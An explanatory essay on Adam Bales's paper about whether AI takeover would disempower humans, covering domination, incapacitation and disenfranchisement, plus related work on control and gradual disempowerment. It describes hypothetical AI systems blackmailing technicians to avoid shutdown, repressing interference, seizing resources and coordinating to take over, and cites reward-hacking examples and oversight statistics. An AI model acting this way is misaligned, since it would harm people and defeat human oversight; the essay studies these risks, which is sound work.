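# Adam Bales on AI takeover and human disempowerment

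## What does Bales mean by AI takeover and human disempowerment?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. Fear of human extinction drives much of the writing on the subject. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks a narrower question, which is whether humans would lose their power if AI systems came to hold a great deal of it. The Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford, where Bales then worked, issued the paper as a working paper in April 2024, and *The Philosophical Quarterly* published the final version in 2025. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, now lists Bales at the AI company Google DeepMind.

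Bales complains that few people had argued that AI takeover would lead to human disempowerment, a claim that can seem too obvious to need a paper. Earlier writers put most of their effort into showing that AI systems might soon seize vast amounts of power, and comparatively little into showing that humans would then have less. For instance, Leonard Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* uses the premise that if AI is able to disempower humanity by 2100 and tries to, it will succeed. That may be true, but it covers only systems that are already trying to disempower humans. A system might instead seek money or computing power without aiming to disempower anyone, and a further argument is needed to show that this would leave people with less power than before.

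The neglect is only partial. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, splits the case for worry into six premises. The fifth is that some AI power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, so Carlsmith saw that this step needs its own defence. Bales also asks what "disempower" means in such a claim, and finds more than one answer.

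Bales leaves two other routes to disempowerment out of the paper. A group of humans might use AI to seize power over everyone else, or AI might spread into so many parts of life that the world becomes too complicated for people to understand or steer. Bales thinks both deserve attention, but neither is a takeover, because the AI systems themselves don't seize power in either case.

### What Bales takes for granted

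Bales writes about AI systems gaining power in roughly Carlsmith's sense, where power is whatever helps "a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives". Money is a clear example because nearly anyone can use it for nearly anything. Technologies with many uses, such as those for computing or generating energy, are also forms of power.

For the sake of argument, Bales assumes that AI systems will seek and gain substantial power, and that their goals will include no concern for human flourishing. Bales does not fully believe this, and doubts in particular that AI will seek power insatiably. But the paper is about what would follow if these assumptions held, which even someone who rejects them can consider.

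The main reason people give for expecting AI to seek power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation, help with a wide variety of final goals. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money isn't part of that goal, but it would pay for research assistants, or for computers to search through possible proofs. If the system chooses its actions by how well they promote its goal, it has a reason to get money. Since more money usually helps more, it may always have a reason to get more.

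This reasoning has gaps. It assumes that the system is goal-driven. Developers might build it that way because such systems are useful, or the structure might emerge in training without anyone intending it, but neither is certain. Bales and colleagues also report the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that the argument should concern the goals future systems will actually have, which may be unlike goals in general.

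The usual reasons for thinking AI systems would succeed are that they may become much more capable than humans at tasks that bring power, that they could become very numerous because copying them is cheap, and that people will voluntarily give them a good deal of power because they are useful. For example, militaries might let them run drones. Bales adds that AI progress could be self-reinforcing, with AI tools helping to build better AI and profits funding more research.

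The assumption that AI will not care about people rests on how hard it is to give a system the goals one wants it to have. Bales and colleagues describe a program that developers trained to win a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. It steered in circles collecting points and did not finish the race. In another experiment, a system learned to collect shields while monsters were attacking it, and kept collecting them in places with no monsters. These toy cases show only that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. Some philosophers think that any system intelligent enough to be dangerous would reflect on its goals and drop the bad ones. Bales and colleagues answer that plenty of intelligent humans have threatened large parts of humanity without doing so.

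### Power over people and power to do things

Carlsmith's definition is good enough for discussing AI gaining power, but Bales uses an older distinction from political theory, between power-over and power-to, to describe what humans might lose.

Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, gave the standard account in 1957, and began with two people in the street. One stands on a corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so anyway, and he has no power over them. The other is a policeman at a junction where most traffic goes straight on. He orders it to turn, and it turns. The difference lies in what would have happened without the order, and Dahl turned this into a measure. Let p₁ be the probability that someone does a thing if you act on them in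 a certain way, and p₂ the probability that they do it if you don't. The amount of your power over them, for that thing and that means, is

M = p₁ − p₂

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the threat made no difference, M would be zero and Dahl would have no power over Jones. Dahl deliberately confined the account to relations among people. Bales puts an AI system in the policeman's place, where the formula works just as well.

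Power-to is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Bales takes the concept from Hanna Pitkin and Peter Morriss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), Pitkin pointed out that "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able", and Morriss treats power as a disposition, which a person can have without using it. Theorists disagree about how power-to relates to power-over. Some think power-over is one kind of power-to, the capacity to impose one's will, while Pitkin and others think the concepts are fundamentally different. Bales needs only the claim that a person can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a hermit who learns to farm gains power-to without gaining power-over.

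Someone can have power over you without leaving you worse off. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players, but they consent to it, and the coach uses it to improve their skills and further their careers. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. So AI power over humans counts as human disempowerment only if something about it is illegitimate.

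### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales uses *domination* to mean illegitimate power-over. This is close to the word's ordinary usage in political philosophy; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it for unjust or oppressive power-over. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests or without considering them.

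*Incapacitation* is the loss of a particular kind of power-to, the capacity to build a flourishing day-to-day life. People are incapacitated when AI systems leave them unable to get food and shelter, form social connections or live in a way they find meaningful.

Bales uses *disenfranchisement* to mean humanity as a whole losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. This loss comes in degrees. If a single human dictator decided everything, humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, because a human would still be shaping civilisation. Most people under such a ruler would have very little say, but a different concept is needed to describe their loss.

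It is possible to have each of these without the other two, though the cases take some choosing.

Suppose an AI system with one modest task blackmails a few hundred technicians into keeping it switched on. The system dominates the technicians, even though they still go home to their families and humans still run the world. Bales's own example, in which a wealthy AI system hires people for its own purposes, is less clear-cut. The work might even make their lives better. Bales would still call this domination if the system had power over the workers and did not use it for their benefit, but one could reasonably disagree, since the same might be true of many human employers.

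AI systems could incapacitate the people of one region by taking its water and farmland for their own use. Those people could no longer feed themselves, even though the AI systems gave them no orders and humans elsewhere went on governing. Bales compares the cumulative effect of many such systems to a plague of locusts, which can strip an area of vegetation without controlling anybody. Global incapacitation is harder to imagine without disenfranchisement, because people who are struggling to eat do not usually have much influence over civilisation. A small, well-supplied elite might keep some, though.

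The strangest case is disenfranchisement alone, in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and build a flourishing society here, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Humans don't go hungry or get ordered about, but they have no say in nearly everything that happens in the galaxy. Bales admits that some readers will not want to call this disempowerment, and leaves the question somewhat open because how natural the word sounds depends partly on how bad one thinks the outcome is.

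Bales also mentions a case that fits none of the three definitions neatly, in which AI systems might shape what people believe and want, and then let them decide. Humans would still make the decisions, so this is not strictly disenfranchisement, but Bales thinks it raises much the same issues.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that the mere capacity to interfere with people at will is enough for domination. On that view, a slave whose kindly master never gives an order is still dominated. Bales does not reject this view, but given the paper's assumptions, it makes AI domination follow too easily, almost immediately. If AI systems outperform and outnumber humans and run the military and the economy, they could plausibly control people if they chose to, and nobody could make them take human interests into account. Robert Sparrow argues on similar grounds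 that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master. There might be exceptions, for instance if AI systems that cared about humans set up institutions to restrain those that did not. Whether AI systems would actually use such power is much less clear, so Bales concentrates on domination that they exercise. If Pettit is right, humans would lose power earlier, and on weaker assumptions about AI behaviour, than in Bales's main arguments.

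### How this relates to extinction and existential catastrophe

Of the three kinds, Bales connects only disenfranchisement with extinction, in both directions. At present, people who care whether humanity survives make many of the decisions that affect its survival. If AI systems without that concern took over those decisions, that safeguard would be gone. Humans would not necessarily die out, since the systems might still find them useful. Extinction, in turn, would normally end human influence. But Bales notes that humans might leave behind a plan that AI systems carried out after humans were gone, and in a sense humanity would then still be directing civilisation.

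Philosophers often use the wider notion of an *existential catastrophe*, which covers extinction and any other event that permanently and drastically destroys the potential for desirable future development. Carlsmith distinguishes humans losing power from existential catastrophe, which are easy to confuse, by making the link between them a separate premise. Someone could accept his first five premises and still deny this sixth one.

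If AI systems dominated humans for thirty years and then left them alone with their prospects intact, humans would have been disempowered without necessarily suffering a permanent loss. Even permanent disempowerment might not count as such a loss. As Carlsmith says, the future would lose much less of its value if the AI systems went on to create something good, perhaps because they were conscious and led happy lives. Carlsmith does not rely on this happening, and is sceptical that intelligent systems will all come to share the right goals because those goals are right.

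An existential catastrophe could also happen without anyone losing power in any of Bales's senses. For example, humanity might hold a fair vote and irreversibly commit itself to a course that squandered almost everything it could have achieved. People would still have decent daily lives, no one would be giving illegitimate orders, and humans would have shaped civilisation.

### Other accounts of how humans might lose power

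Bales's definition of takeover requires AI systems to seize something. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose their influence without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. They observe that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot work without people. In the United States, around 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending amounts to around 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and their spending would count for less. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented. Companies that kept humans in charge out of principle would tend to lose out to competitors that didn't.

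Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two economic outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable, and may even get richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. The first is close to Bales's disenfranchisement and the second to his incapacitation. Domination has no clear counterpart, which makes sense if the process does not depend on anyone giving orders.

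The two accounts disagree more about what it would take for humans to lose power than about what they might lose. In the paper's notes, Bales grants that many AI systems with modest goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise humanity without aiming to, but sets this case aside because modelling it would need a separate paper. That seems a fair choice for one article, but it means that an argument against takeover in Bales's sense doesn't show that humans will keep their power. Kulveit and colleagues also take the further step that Carlsmith treats separately, counting the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe. They say that even the comfortable version would be an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they chose.

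In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who warn about losing control of AI rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does. A person or group needs four abilities to be in control, and control can fail at any of them: setting and revising goals; sensing what is going on, deciding and intervening; coping with disturbances; and keeping the various parts of the effort working towards the same goals.

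Chin and colleagues say that human disempowerment, as Bales describes it, is similar to what they mean by loss of control. They call domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement three "mechanisms", which is slightly inaccurate. For Bales these are kinds of loss, and how AI might cause each one is a separate question. The two concepts still overlap, most of all for power-to, since someone who can set goals and achieve them has the capacity to act.

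The more important difference is that, for Chin and colleagues, humans can lose control without AI gaining any. In their example, people use AI to generate so much fake evidence that a court may become unable to do its job, though no AI system has taken it over or is aiming to. This doesn't require anything like superintelligence, and they say the potential for it already exists. It also falls outside Bales's subject, because Bales starts by assuming that AI systems have acquired substantial power. Chin and colleagues would add that one should always ask who has lost control and at what level, since an individual can lose it while a government keeps it. Bales's scheme makes a similar distinction, since domination and incapacitation can happen to individuals, while disenfranchisement happens to the species.

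For a third comparison, Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) lists three extreme endpoints that people tend to conflate: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment. They define disempowerment as permanently losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. This can happen while people remain numerous and prosperous. As in Kulveit and colleagues' account, it need not begin with a disaster. People might delegate one decision after another to AI, each time for a good reason, until the institutions that could reverse the process no longer work.

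Permanent disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki describe it, is nearly Bales's disenfranchisement with permanence added. They use one quantity for how much effective influence humans have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another for the probability that humans keep or regain their influence after some hazardous process has begun. They say that the scale is conceptual shorthand and that nobody has calibrated it. A low value on it does not establish permanent disempowerment, because humans might later regain their influence. If AI systems ran civilisation for fifty years and humans then recovered their position, Bales could say that humanity had been disenfranchised for fifty years, but Sienicki and Sienicki would say that it had not been permanently disempowered.

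Their scheme has no separate category for domination or incapacitation, so it would not capture a world in which AI systems coerced a great many people while humans kept their overall influence. However, it requires stronger evidence than Bales's does. To establish permanent disempowerment, one must show that AI has taken over important decisions and explain why humans could not take them back.

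## If AI systems gain power, do humans lose it?

The quickest argument for answering yes appeals to what power is. Bales sets it out in order to reject it:

1. Power has a dual nature: whenever one party gains power, this disempowers another.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. Therefore, AI systems will disempower humans.

AI systems gaining power doesn't strictly imply that humans lose it, because the losers might be animals or aliens, even setting aside what "power" means. Bales gives this possibility little weight. If AI systems gained enough power to disempower others on a large scale, humans would very likely be among those disempowered.

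Versions of the first premise are old. In *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, Read (2011) finds the idea in Thucydides and among the early modern mercantilists, who thought that nations grew rich by impoverishing their trading partners. The political scientist John Mearsheimer still holds that states try to maximise their share of world power, which means gaining it at other states' expense. These writers mostly treat power as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain equals the other's loss. Bales avoids this stronger claim because defending it would require showing that humans lose the very thing that AI systems gain, or finding a common unit for adding up the gains and losses. The dual nature claim requires only that somebody else end up disempowered.

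### Why the simple argument fails

On Bales's account, domination always disempowers whoever is dominated. But people can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. Bales imagines a researcher who develops a cure for cancer. The resulting wealth lets the researcher do many new things, and the patients who recover can do more as well.

The second premise, however, is about power-to. The main reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, which concerns whatever helps a system achieve its goals, whether or not this also brings control over people. So the premises are that dominating people disempowers them and that AI systems will gain power-to. It doesn't follow that AI systems will disempower humans. The argument looked valid only because it used "power" in two senses.

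Bales words this a little loosely, saying first that domination has a dual nature and then that power-over does. Only the first can be right, since the honourable basketball coach has power over the players without disempowering them. Read makes a similar point about Dahl's definition of power, which doesn't require people to act against their interests. A good teacher or parent has this kind of power too. According to Read, the definition became zero-sum when political scientists studied power in practice, because they looked almost exclusively at conflicts. The slip doesn't weaken Bales's objection, since the second premise isn't about power-over either.

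One might still doubt that the two kinds of power are separate enough for the objection to work. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that power-to also refers to social relations, and that the two are aspects of a single concept of social power. Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, replies that this is a substantive point about how much people depend on one another, and that it doesn't affect the concept of power as an ability. It probably doesn't matter for Bales who is right. The cancer researcher surely depends on other people, but those people don't necessarily lose power when the researcher gains it.

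A better argument has to show either that AI systems will come to dominate humans, or that they will disempower humans by acquiring or using power-to, even though power-to has no dual nature in general. In their survey, Bales and colleagues mention both possibilities together: AI systems might disempower humans to stop them interfering, and might seize resources that humans rely on. Bales's paper treats them separately, which is useful because they rest on different assumptions.

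### If AI systems gain power over people

AI systems that seek power-to could have two reasons to seek power over humans as well. People can do useful work, so controlling their labour is one way of getting things done. People can also get in the way, by switching a system off or building a competitor to it. Bales is already assuming that AI systems get the power they seek, so if they have reason to seek power over humans, they will plausibly acquire it. (This works only if AI systems are strong enough to control people but still have some use for them or something to fear from them.)

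Amy Allen, whose *Rethinking Power* (1998) is the source of the coach example, points to two views that give different answers about whether this would be domination. On the first, power over people dominates them unless its holder exercises it for their benefit. Since Bales assumes that AI systems won't care about human flourishing, domination follows almost immediately. On the second, power over people doesn't dominate them if they in fact benefit, whatever the power is for. An AI system that directed people by paying them well might then not dominate them. To conclude that it would, one would also have to assume that AI systems will use their power in ways that leave people worse off, perhaps because force works better for them than payment.

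Bales takes the stricter view, and says we should weigh the harm of domination against whatever good the arrangement does. The political theorist Steven Lukes seems closer to the more permissive view. Read reports that Lukes came to reserve "domination" for power that some people have over others at their expense.

The strict view has an awkward consequence, which shows up in the example Bales uses to explain AI goals. A system for trading stocks could have a narrowly scoped goal, such as advising within the next minute on whether to make a particular trade. Or it could have a broadly scoped goal, such as making money, with more always being better and no constraints on when or how. Bales takes the term "broadly scoped" from Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, and uses it for goals that apply to long timeframes and large scales.

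Suppose the system has the narrow goal, and a trader buys some shares only because the system recommended them. By Dahl's measure, the system has a little power over the trader. It is trying to give correct advice and has no concern for the trader's welfare, so the strict view, read literally, implies that it dominates the trader, which can't be what anyone has in mind. Bales could say that the power is legitimate because the trader asked for advice and can ignore it. But then legitimacy depends on consent as well as on whose benefit the power serves, and a well-paid employee of an AI system might have consented too.

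The adviser poses no threat of incapacitation. It might have some use for human help during its minute, but it has no reason to take over anyone's life. Even an AI system that wanted more than this could hire people on ordinary terms and protect itself by keeping a few dangerous technologies out of human hands, much as governments already do.

If the same system aimed to make as much money as possible, it would have a reason to get as much work as it could out of people, since every extra hour might bring in a little more. It would also have a reason to treat even minor interference as a threat, since a regulator's fine or a union's slowdown at one factory would slightly reduce how much it made. Bales thinks that such a system might respond with repressive measures. In a milder example from Ngo and colleagues, a system rewarded in training for making money on the stock market might learn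 to manipulate the market illegally. That example illustrates badly chosen rewards and doesn't show that the system would want money without limit. Bales treats it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop broadly-scoped goals.

Whether humans are disenfranchised depends on the same question. A system can assess one stock trade without running civilisation. But if its goal is to make unlimited money over an unlimited period, tax law and what factories produce become relevant to it, and eventually so does what the whole economy is for. If it already has enough power over humans, it can use that power to direct civilisation's resources towards its goal.

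Bales stipulates that systems with narrowly-scoped goals don't care about minuscule improvements in their chance of success. Without this condition, a system with only one modest task might still want to be as certain as possible of completing it. The stock adviser could then have a reason to seize more computing power, or to guard against being switched off, if this raised its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.91 per cent. The stipulation is fair enough as a definition, but it means that giving an AI system a short, small task is not enough to make its goal narrow in Bales's sense.

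### If AI systems take or change what people need

The other argument starts from how AI systems might acquire power-to, and it doesn't require them to control anybody. Some ways of acquiring power-to leave other people no worse off. For example, someone who invents a new mining technology may increase the supply of a metal for everyone. But theft deprives the victim, and legal acquisition can also deprive people when the easily obtained supply of something is limited. If an AI system buys up the cheap energy in a region, people there may have to manage with less.

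Using power-to can have the same effect. Bales draws on the German sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who pointed out that anyone who changes the physical world also changes the conditions in which others live. A person who plants trees or poisons forests "decides possibilities and burdens for generations to follow". Harrington, in *Heinrich Popitz, 'Phenomena of Power'*, describes this as the power of "facts on the ground", which includes settling land and controlling resources. People can exercise it without threatening anyone or even knowing who will be affected. Popitz distinguishes it from the power to punish and reward, and from authority that people accept inwardly.

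Popitz also uses an imaginary prison camp to show how control of a resource can grow into control of people. A few inmates build a stove, which at first only lets them cook. Others begin to supply it and do jobs for its owners, who gradually gain a monopoly over preparing food. AI systems might likewise turn power-to into power over humans, and then everything in the previous argument would apply again, including domination. But incapacitation doesn't depend on this step.

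Consider the stock-trading system again. If it only has to give advice within a minute, it needs some electricity and some market data, and people can easily spare both. If it wants as much money as possible, it has a reason to acquire land, energy, factories and computers for as long as these bring in more. Given enough power, it might take nearly all of them and leave people without what they need for a decent life. (One could quibble that money is worth something only while there is somebody to trade with, so this particular system would have some reason to keep an economy going. But its trading partners could be other AI systems.)

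This argument doesn't depend on humans being useful or dangerous. If the system could do everything better than people could, and they had no hope of stopping it, it would have no reason to control them, but it would still have a reason to take their farmland. Being useless might even make things worse for humans, because the system would have one less reason not to harm them.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the extreme version of this, in which the AI doesn't hate or love you, but "you are made of atoms that it can use for something else". The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* defends the same idea by pointing to the energy stored in the biosphere. Bales calls the idea chilling, but says a system would need extraordinarily broad goals before it was worth using people's bodies as raw material, and thinks it far from established that AI systems will have such goals. Much narrower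 goals would be enough to lead an AI system to incapacitate people.

Humans could also become disenfranchised in this way if AI systems left them with so little that they couldn't build a civilisation worth having. The table shows what must be true for each argument to establish each kind of loss.

| | AI systems gain power over humans | AI systems gain power-to |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | They exercise the power illegitimately. On the strict view, it is enough that they don't exercise it for people's benefit. | They use it to gain illegitimate power over humans. |
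| Incapacitation | Broadly-scoped goals lead them to extract as much labour as possible or repress minor interference. | Broadly-scoped goals lead them to take or spoil what people need to live well. |
| Disenfranchisement | Broadly-scoped goals lead them to direct civilisation through the people they control. | Broadly-scoped goals lead them to take most resources, perhaps leaving humans the Earth. |

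Four of the six cells include broadly-scoped goals, but humans might lose power even if AI systems lack such goals. A great many AI stock advisers, each using a little electricity, could together use a lot. If they coordinated, they might behave like a single system with a broad goal. Bales also imagines AI systems signing a binding contract to seize control of civilisation and use it for all their goals. If seizing control were easy enough, this could be the easiest way for each system to achieve something quite modest. Bales notes that this relies on strong assumptions about how powerful AI systems are and how well they coordinate. Since Bales sets cumulative effects aside, the table gives conditions under which each loss becomes plausible but doesn't show that humans are safe without them.

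### The galaxy case

The last cell of the table includes the case in which humans keep the Earth and AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. Bales describes two ways this could happen. AI systems with broadly scoped goals might have some minimal concern for human flourishing and autonomy, contrary to what Bales otherwise assumes. Or they might have no such concern, but humans might have weapons so destructive, and so likely to survive a first attack, that taking the Earth wouldn't be worth the risk.

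Bales says that humanity would be largely disenfranchised in this case. Whether that is right depends on how one measures influence, which the paper doesn't specify. One could measure humanity's share of all influence over civilisation, or how much humans can still shape, regardless of what AI systems are doing elsewhere. Bales doesn't draw this distinction.

Let H be the amount that humans can shape and A the amount that AI systems can shape, supposing for simplicity that the two don't overlap. Then humanity's share is

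H / (H + A)

Suppose the Earth counts as 1 unit, and at first humans shape all of it and nobody shapes anything else. Their share is 100 per cent. AI systems then spread across the galaxy and shape 999 units there. Humans still shape 1 unit, but their share has fallen to 0.1 per cent.

If disenfranchisement means a falling share of influence, then any AI gain is a human loss by definition, unless humans gain in proportion. The simple argument would then work for disenfranchisement, but its conclusion would mean much less. By the same definition, if aliens already run most of the Milky Way, humanity lost nearly all its influence long before computers existed.

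If disenfranchisement means a fall in what humans can shape, whether humans are disenfranchised in the galaxy case depends on the comparison. They have lost nothing compared with today. But Bales defines disenfranchisement as losing "whatever influence we would otherwise have", which suggests comparing the case with a future in which AI systems had not taken over. If humans would have stayed on Earth anyway, they still haven't lost anything. If they would have gone on to settle 100 units of the galaxy, they have lost 99 of them to AI systems, which would be a real loss even though nobody on Earth had ever experienced it.

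In most less remote cases, the two measures move together, because humans and AI systems would be deciding the same things. Bales mentions a mixed society in which AI systems hold the majority of control. If they can outvote humans on a new law, a smaller human share also means humans can bring about less. The measures diverge in the galaxy case because the AI systems are making decisions about places that humans never governed. The relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe differs from the galaxy case because humans and AI systems share one economy, so people with a smaller share of it lose the ability to direct it.

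Sienicki and Sienicki propose a measure that doesn't depend on humans' share of power but still gives a harsher result in the galaxy case. They ask whether humans have the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI activity. Humans who ran the Earth well but had no say over what AI systems did around other stars would do badly on the last criterion.

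A falling share can also matter because of what it leads to. Read discusses the argument that how much power one has now depends on one's chances of winning a future war. Read thinks we should neither quickly dismiss nor quickly embrace this argument, but it fits the version of the galaxy case in which only human weapons keep AI systems away from the Earth. As the AI civilisation grows, it might find a way to destroy those weapons before anyone could use them, and humans would then control the Earth only until the AI systems had a use for it.

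## What would have to be true for humans to lose most of their power?

Bales ends the paper with ten claims that would help to settle whether AI takeover would disempower humans. They matter most for radical disempowerment, where humans lose most of their power and not just a little of it. Four of them are about goals:

1. Some AI systems will be goal-driven.
2. Some of those systems will have broadly-scoped goals, such as making as much money as possible without limit.
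3. Humans won't control these goals well enough to make them compatible with human flourishing.
4. The goals will give the systems reason to seek power.

Three are about whether AI systems that seek power would get it:

5. Some goal-driven systems will be substantially more capable than humans at a range of relevant tasks.
6. Goal-driven systems will outnumber humans.
7. Humans will voluntarily hand these systems substantial power.

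The last three are about the circumstances:

8. There is a range of capability, the Goldilocks zone, in which AI systems can control humans but still benefit from their labour or fear their resistance.
9. Force gets AI systems that labour, and removes that threat, more effectively than peaceful cooperation does.
10. AI systems will seek power-to in contexts where acquiring it disempowers others.

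Radical disempowerment doesn't require all ten. A single system that could take the world's farmland wouldn't need to outnumber anyone, and it wouldn't matter whether it had any use for human workers. All ten together wouldn't guarantee disempowerment either, since rival AI systems might get in each other's way. So estimating ten probabilities and multiplying them would be a mistake.

### Will AI systems have dangerous goals?

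One could deny that AI systems will be goal-driven. Bales reports an argument, based on the philosopher John Haugeland's work, that having a goal requires giving a damn about something, which requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales thinks this should shift our views but isn't decisive, because developers might build systems that do give a damn, and because a weaker kind of goal-directedness may be enough to cause trouble. For example, a system that reliably picked whichever action made the most money would compete with people for resources whether or not it cared about money.

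In a separate paper, *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2025), Bales examines a well-known argument for predicting how advanced AI will behave from very few assumptions. It relies on the idea of expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value an agent puts on each possible outcome by how likely the agent thinks that outcome is, then adding up the results. (Using money for value, a coin toss that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3.) Mathematicians have proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility, and an agent that violates the axioms seems open to exploitation. Suppose an agent has an apple, but prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots. It will pay a penny to swap its apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the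 carrot for an apple, which leaves it with an apple again and three pence less. According to the argument, a very capable AI system surely wouldn't fall for this, so it will act as if it maximises expected utility.

Bales thinks the argument fails at every step. Nobody has found a way to make an agent lose for certain just because it violates the continuity axiom. Removing every exploitable preference also takes effort that developers may have better uses for. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences like the fruit trader's and still survive fierce competition. Fraudsters mostly rely on false information, which consistent preferences don't protect against.

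Even if the argument worked, it wouldn't help much with the ten claims. We can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility by choosing the utilities to fit. Perhaps the fruit trader values a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple. An AI system whose only goal is to give good advice on one stock trade in the next minute could maximise expected utility just as well as one whose goal is to get all the money in the world. Bales grants that avoiding exploitation may push AI systems to behave roughly like maximisers, but we'd still need to know something about their goals to predict what they'll do.

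Evidence that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks also doesn't settle whether they have broadly-scoped goals. A system might complete a week-long project and have no goals concerning anything that happens after it delivers the result. Better evidence of a broadly-scoped goal would be a system that kept gathering money or computing power, without being told to, when it already had enough for its task.

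Bales lists several reasons for hope about human control of these goals. Imperfect control might be enough to secure minimal respect for humans. Training might leave AI systems with rules against pursuing their goals by harming people. Language models might make it easier to give AI systems the goals we want, and developers might decline to deploy systems that disregard human flourishing.

There is some evidence that developers can teach a language model something that carries over to quite different situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the scores but didn't help on separate audits, so the scores may overstate how much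 this more obvious method teaches. These experiments measured behaviour in tests, and a much more capable system might behave well in tests for other reasons.

### Could AI systems gain power?

The best-known measure of how capable AI agents are comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve relating an AI agent's chance of success to the time people took. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and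 colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Time horizons are strong evidence of rapid progress, but they're easy to misread. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long a system can work alone. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know little about a project when they start. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, which tends to involve other people and results that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and that AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful.

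The writer Naam (2026) makes a stronger complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Estimates based on METR's benchmark put the length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time at 33 times the length found inside OpenAI and 41 times the length found inside Google. This gap is mainly a reason to doubt predictions about when AI will be able to do a given job, whereas Bales's claim requires that AI systems become much better than humans at tasks that bring power. These plausibly include writing software, doing AI research, winning political support and commanding an army, but METR's software tasks provide little evidence about the last two.

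Whether goal-driven systems will outnumber humans depends partly on how one counts them. Bales says it doesn't matter here whether there are many systems or many copies of one running at once. Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). That gives an idea of the scale at one company, but a fairly small number of agents could have made a billion decisions.

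The same figures are relevant to whether humans will hand over power voluntarily. They come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. IT之家 reports that Anthropic graded about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records by how much of the work AI did. Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, where leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while humans supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Claude models also did the grading, which is some reason to treat the exact percentage with caution.

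Anthropic was willing to delegate a lot of important work within six months. But delegating work is different from giving up power for good, because Anthropic could in principle take the work back. It is harder to judge how much people are really supervising. A system that checks actions before agents carry them out blocked about 0.002 per cent of them. Another flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, of which about 50 went to human reviewers. If the automatic checks work well, this might be a sensible use of people's time, but it means that humans rely on AI to identify what they need to review.

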